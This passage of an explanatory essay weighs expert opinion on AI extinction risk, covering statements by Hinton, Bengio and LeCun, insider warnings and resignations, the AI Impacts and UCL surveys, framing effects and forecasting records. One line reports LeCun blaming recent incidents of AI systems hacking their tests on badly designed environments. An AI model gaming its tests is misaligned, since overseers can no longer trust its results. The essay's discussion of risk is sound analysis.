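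Deferring to experts is also safest when their predictions have been checked, and nobody has a record of predicting what superintelligence does. This weakens the third premise but doesn't refute it, because most people can't judge the technical arguments themselves. And on narrower questions, such as what current systems can do, machine-learning researchers' opinions deserve more weight than almost anyone else's.

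### The same appeal from the worried

Worried people use the same argument with the second premise reversed, and since 2023 they have had very famous names to cite. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* reports that the heads of leading AI companies signed it too, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gave no reasons and no probability, so any force it has comes from who signed it.

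But LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, blames the recent hacking incidents on badly designed test environments and calls them "totally preventable" in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. All three men won the prize for the same line of work, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A two-to-one majority also carries little weight, especially among people who have worked together for decades.

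*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* is a forum post about how much weight the three men's views deserve. The author credits them for sticking with neural networks through years when most of the field had lost interest. But the resemblance to the brain that drew them to neural networks probably isn't why the method works, and like nearly everyone else they failed to foresee how fast AI would progress. The author concludes that they deserve more weight than most sources, but that nobody is an expert on this question in the way physicists were on the atomic bomb. The author thinks a friend who changed his mind about AI risk because of Hinton moved too far.

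Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, but in August 2026 he told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that LeCun also calls any estimate a wild guess, though he considers AI doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

A much longer list of names comes from employees of frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the total later passed 1,300. They include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for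 controlling the pace of such development.

The statement doesn't call for a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause". The statement doesn't mention extinction either. Anyone who cites it as proof that over a thousand insiders expect AI to kill everyone repeats Etzioni's mistake of treating an answer to one question as an answer to another.

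Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, was more direct. His job is much more relevant to the question than a prize for neural networks. In September 2026 a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed that AI might wipe out humanity. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was talking about future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that he considers the current risks low. Hubinger knows the arguments and the systems, so his reasons are worth hearing, but no one has a tested method for turning them into a percentage.

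### Interests and resignations

Hubinger wrote this a few weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations, and inviting regulation that would protect them from competitors. But LeCun, himself a critic of Anthropic, told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, such talk loses the companies money, which makes the charge harder to believe. LeCun has interests too, since he runs an AI company, AMI Labs, and a frightened public might demand rules that hurt it.

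Insiders also see models before release, which is a reason to listen to them but makes their warnings hard to check. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, presents distance from the industry as an advantage. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that "many computer scientists without formal connections to Silicon Valley" share his doubt that agents built on today's language models could become superintelligent on their own. He doesn't say how many. People without those connections have less money at stake, but they also haven't seen the unreleased models.

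Besides money, self-selection can bias expert opinion. Safety researchers mostly chose their field because they already thought AI might be dangerous, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it seems. A commenter on Alexander's 2015 post made a similar point about AI researchers who believe in superintelligence, comparing them to astrophysicists who hope to find life on Mars. Alexander replied that people may dismiss AI researchers as biased, as long as they don't also dismiss everyone else as ignorant, since that would leave nobody to trust. That is a fair reply to people who reject all testimony, but a listener can discount both groups somewhat and still learn from each. Self-selection probably also makes other machine-learning researchers less worried as a group, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it more powerful.

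Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. Selection may explain this too, since several of Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company, and people tend to hire and promote those who agree with them. Another possible explanation is that senior people know more.

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs. Once a listener is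 convinced that he is sincere, the size of his sacrifice adds nothing more, and the question is how good his reasons are. Public resignations are also a skewed sample, because employees who think the danger is small and stay in their jobs rarely make the news.

A statement against interest could also come from the other side. If a prominent safety researcher said that the risk was negligible and their field should shrink, that would be stronger evidence than the same statement from the head of an AI company.

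## What surveys of AI researchers show, and what they cannot

A survey can show whether most machine-learning researchers are worried, provided it asks about worry. Two large surveys did, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, more than half of the researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In the other, about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry.

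### Two surveys and two questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the first survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. Respondents had to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability they gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent, with 38 percent of respondents giving it at least 10 percent. Still, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

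Seniority made little difference. Of all respondents, 58 percent gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 56 percent of those with over 10,000 citations and 48 percent of those with 20 or more years in their field.

The second survey comes from University College London. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses they collected in summer 2024 from people who had posted AI papers online. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them. Another 4.0 percent fell under "alignment and control", which the team counted separately, although losing control of AI is the main way people expect it to cause extinction. Adding the small categories for disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total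 to at most 10 percent.

No single worry was common. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, while privacy got 4.0 percent and environmental harm 1.3 percent. The low figure for privacy doesn't show that AI researchers don't care about it. Yet Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not". The London team's survey can't support that answer, for much the same reason that Etzioni's poll about dates couldn't show that researchers were calm about danger.

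Ten researchers could each put the chance of extinction at 10 percent and still name misinformation as their greatest worry, perhaps because it is already happening. AI Impacts would correctly report a median of 10 percent, and the London team would correctly report that no one put existential risk first. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still worry about it most, because so much is at stake. The share of people who name a risk first is therefore very weak evidence of how likely they think it is.

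The two surveys produced mostly similar results on similar questions. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

So "most researchers are not worried" is true in the sense that most have bigger worries than extinction, but not in the sense that most consider the chance negligible. Of those whom AI Impacts asked, 55 percent said that concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. Someone can hold that view and still see a 5 percent chance of disaster, because they can think a danger is real and also think that most people fear it for bad reasons.

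### What wording does to the answers

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. AI Impacts looked for such effects in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of its question about extinction. The medians and means below come from that survey.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
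|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Respondents nevertheless gave it a higher number, perhaps because a specific scenario is easier to picture than a vague one. The differences are small compared with the spread of opinion within each group, but they are a reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement.

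Wording had much larger effects on answers about dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Respondents asked for the year matching a given probability also expected machines to outperform people at every task about twice as soon as those asked for the probability for a given year.

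The most extreme case comes from another study, of college graduates. Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. She argues that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Both points are reasonable, but AI Impacts could settle the question by asking AI researchers for answers in the "1 in X" version.

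### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Critics have also objected to who paid for the survey, what it asked and who chose to answer it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on reducing existential risk, funded it. Grace replies that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went on paying respondents $50 each to make the sample more representative. This is a good answer to the suspicion that she slanted the results, but funders can still influence which questions get asked, and a funder who worries about extinction is more likely to pay for questions about it.

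The critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. They also connect the survey with effective altruism, a movement that has come to treat AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain they are. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Respondents were also free to answer zero. But people who have to put a number on something may take it more seriously than they otherwise would, and AI Impacts can't rule that out by rewording a question that still mentions extinction. The London team's open question avoids this problem, but it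 records only each person's top worry.

Self-selection is the most serious objection, because 85 percent of the people contacted didn't take part. Grace says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because of the questions. She accepts that safety researchers were probably more eager to respond. But only about 10 percent of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had thought about them little or not at all also gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment.

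That shows that the result didn't come from people strongly concerned about AI risk, but those who didn't take part may still think differently from those who did. When AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, it asked people who declined to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks.

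By a rough calculation, the median for everyone contacted would drop below 5 percent if fewer than 49 percent of nonrespondents would have given the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with the 58 percent of respondents who did. A gap of nine points is quite possible. But even if only a quarter of nonrespondents would have given it at least 5 percent, about 30 percent of everyone contacted would hold that view. Nonresponse could therefore change the median, but it is much less likely to overturn the finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk.

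### Limits of the London survey

The London survey is more exposed to self-selection. Its 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started it, but O'Donovan and colleagues analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4 percent of the 99,516 people invited. They offered no payment and surveyed people only in English. They assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results.

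Neither survey provides much evidence about the people building the most capable systems. In the London sample, 77 percent worked at universities or other research organisations. In the AI Impacts survey, people in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

Both surveys are also getting old. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog still didn't list them in January 2026. There are signs that opinion has shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two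 questions differ, though, and the comparison means little unless the two groups of researchers are similar. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* can't replace a survey, because nobody knows what the employees who didn't sign think.

### Different experts, different answers

Surveys of published AI researchers also assume that these are the right people to ask. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that brought together specialists and 88 superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past forecasts, whatever their field. Grace and colleagues summarise the median answers on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The last row of the table comes from a survey of AI safety leaders in February 2026.

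| Group | Median | Outcome by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Extinction |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | Extinction |
| AI experts | 3% | Extinction |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | Extinction |
| 59 AI safety leaders | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |

The highest figure is 66 times the lowest. Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions, since permanent disempowerment covers many futures in which people survive. Part may come from the four eventful years between the two surveys. The safety leaders are also a self-selected group, and these 59 were the ones who agreed to make their answers public. The tournament samples were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from about 0.5 to 10 percent.

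Superforecasters and AI experts offer different kinds of evidence that their forecasts can be trusted. Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on questions unrelated to machine learning that resolve within a year or two. AI experts know the subject, but most have no forecasting record. The tournament gave the two groups months to persuade each other, and they disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

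### How the forecasts have turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, has scored the forecasts whose outcomes were known. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by then, and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

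The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 did no better on mathematics. One question asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one without further human help. Their combined forecast gave even odds of this by around the middle of the century, about 20 years later than their forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, followed in November, also produced with AI. In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem with an argument one of its models had found.

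This one miss stands out because it was so bad, but a fair measure of the researchers' accuracy would cover all 39 tasks in the survey. Researchers haven't always underestimated progress, either. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers later moved their forecasts to later dates for 15. But their forecasts are clearly unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer.

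It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI must also have underestimated the danger. To see why that doesn't follow, split the risk in two:

P(extinction) = P(very powerful AI) × P(extinction | very powerful AI).

A superforecaster could reach an estimate of 0.38 percent by giving very powerful AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and extinction a 0.76 percent chance if it did. Learning that such AI was certain to arrive would only double the estimate, to 0.76 percent. To reach 25 percent, the forecaster would also have to raise the chance of extinction given such AI from 0.76 to 25 percent, and proofs in mathematics provide little evidence about that chance.

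If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to prepare, which could raise the second factor as well. On the other hand, AI can now settle famous problems and hasn't caused a catastrophe. This is mild evidence for the sceptics, since most worried people expected the danger to come from more capable systems. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of extinction risk.

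The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it regularly asks the same computer scientists, economists, industry staff and superforecasters for predictions about AI. Many of the questions will resolve within a few years, so the panel should eventually show whose forecasts about capabilities and economic effects deserve trust, but forecasts of extinction will remain hard to check.

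### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give these numbers no weight, because a probability needs a basis that other people can check. Insurers can count past car crashes, and astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. People can't improve that judgement through practice, because they get no feedback on it.

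They also doubt that a good forecasting record helps, because it is weak evidence of how well someone judges rare disasters. If a hundred similar disasters were possible, a forecaster who gave each a 3 percent chance would expect about three to happen, and one who said 0.38 percent would probably expect none. Observers could then begin to tell who was right by counting the disasters that happened. But extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

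Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but thinks they are still worth having. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on a guess about the future. She would rather it used the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

Grace is right that nobody can avoid guessing, but a government doesn't always need a precise number. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. If requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is worthwhile at a risk of 0.4 percent, it is also worthwhile at 25 percent. The disagreement matters for expensive measures, such as a long halt to frontier development, which might be worthwhile at 25 percent but not at 0.4. People most want a number from the experts for decisions like these, but the experts' estimates differ too much to settle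 them.
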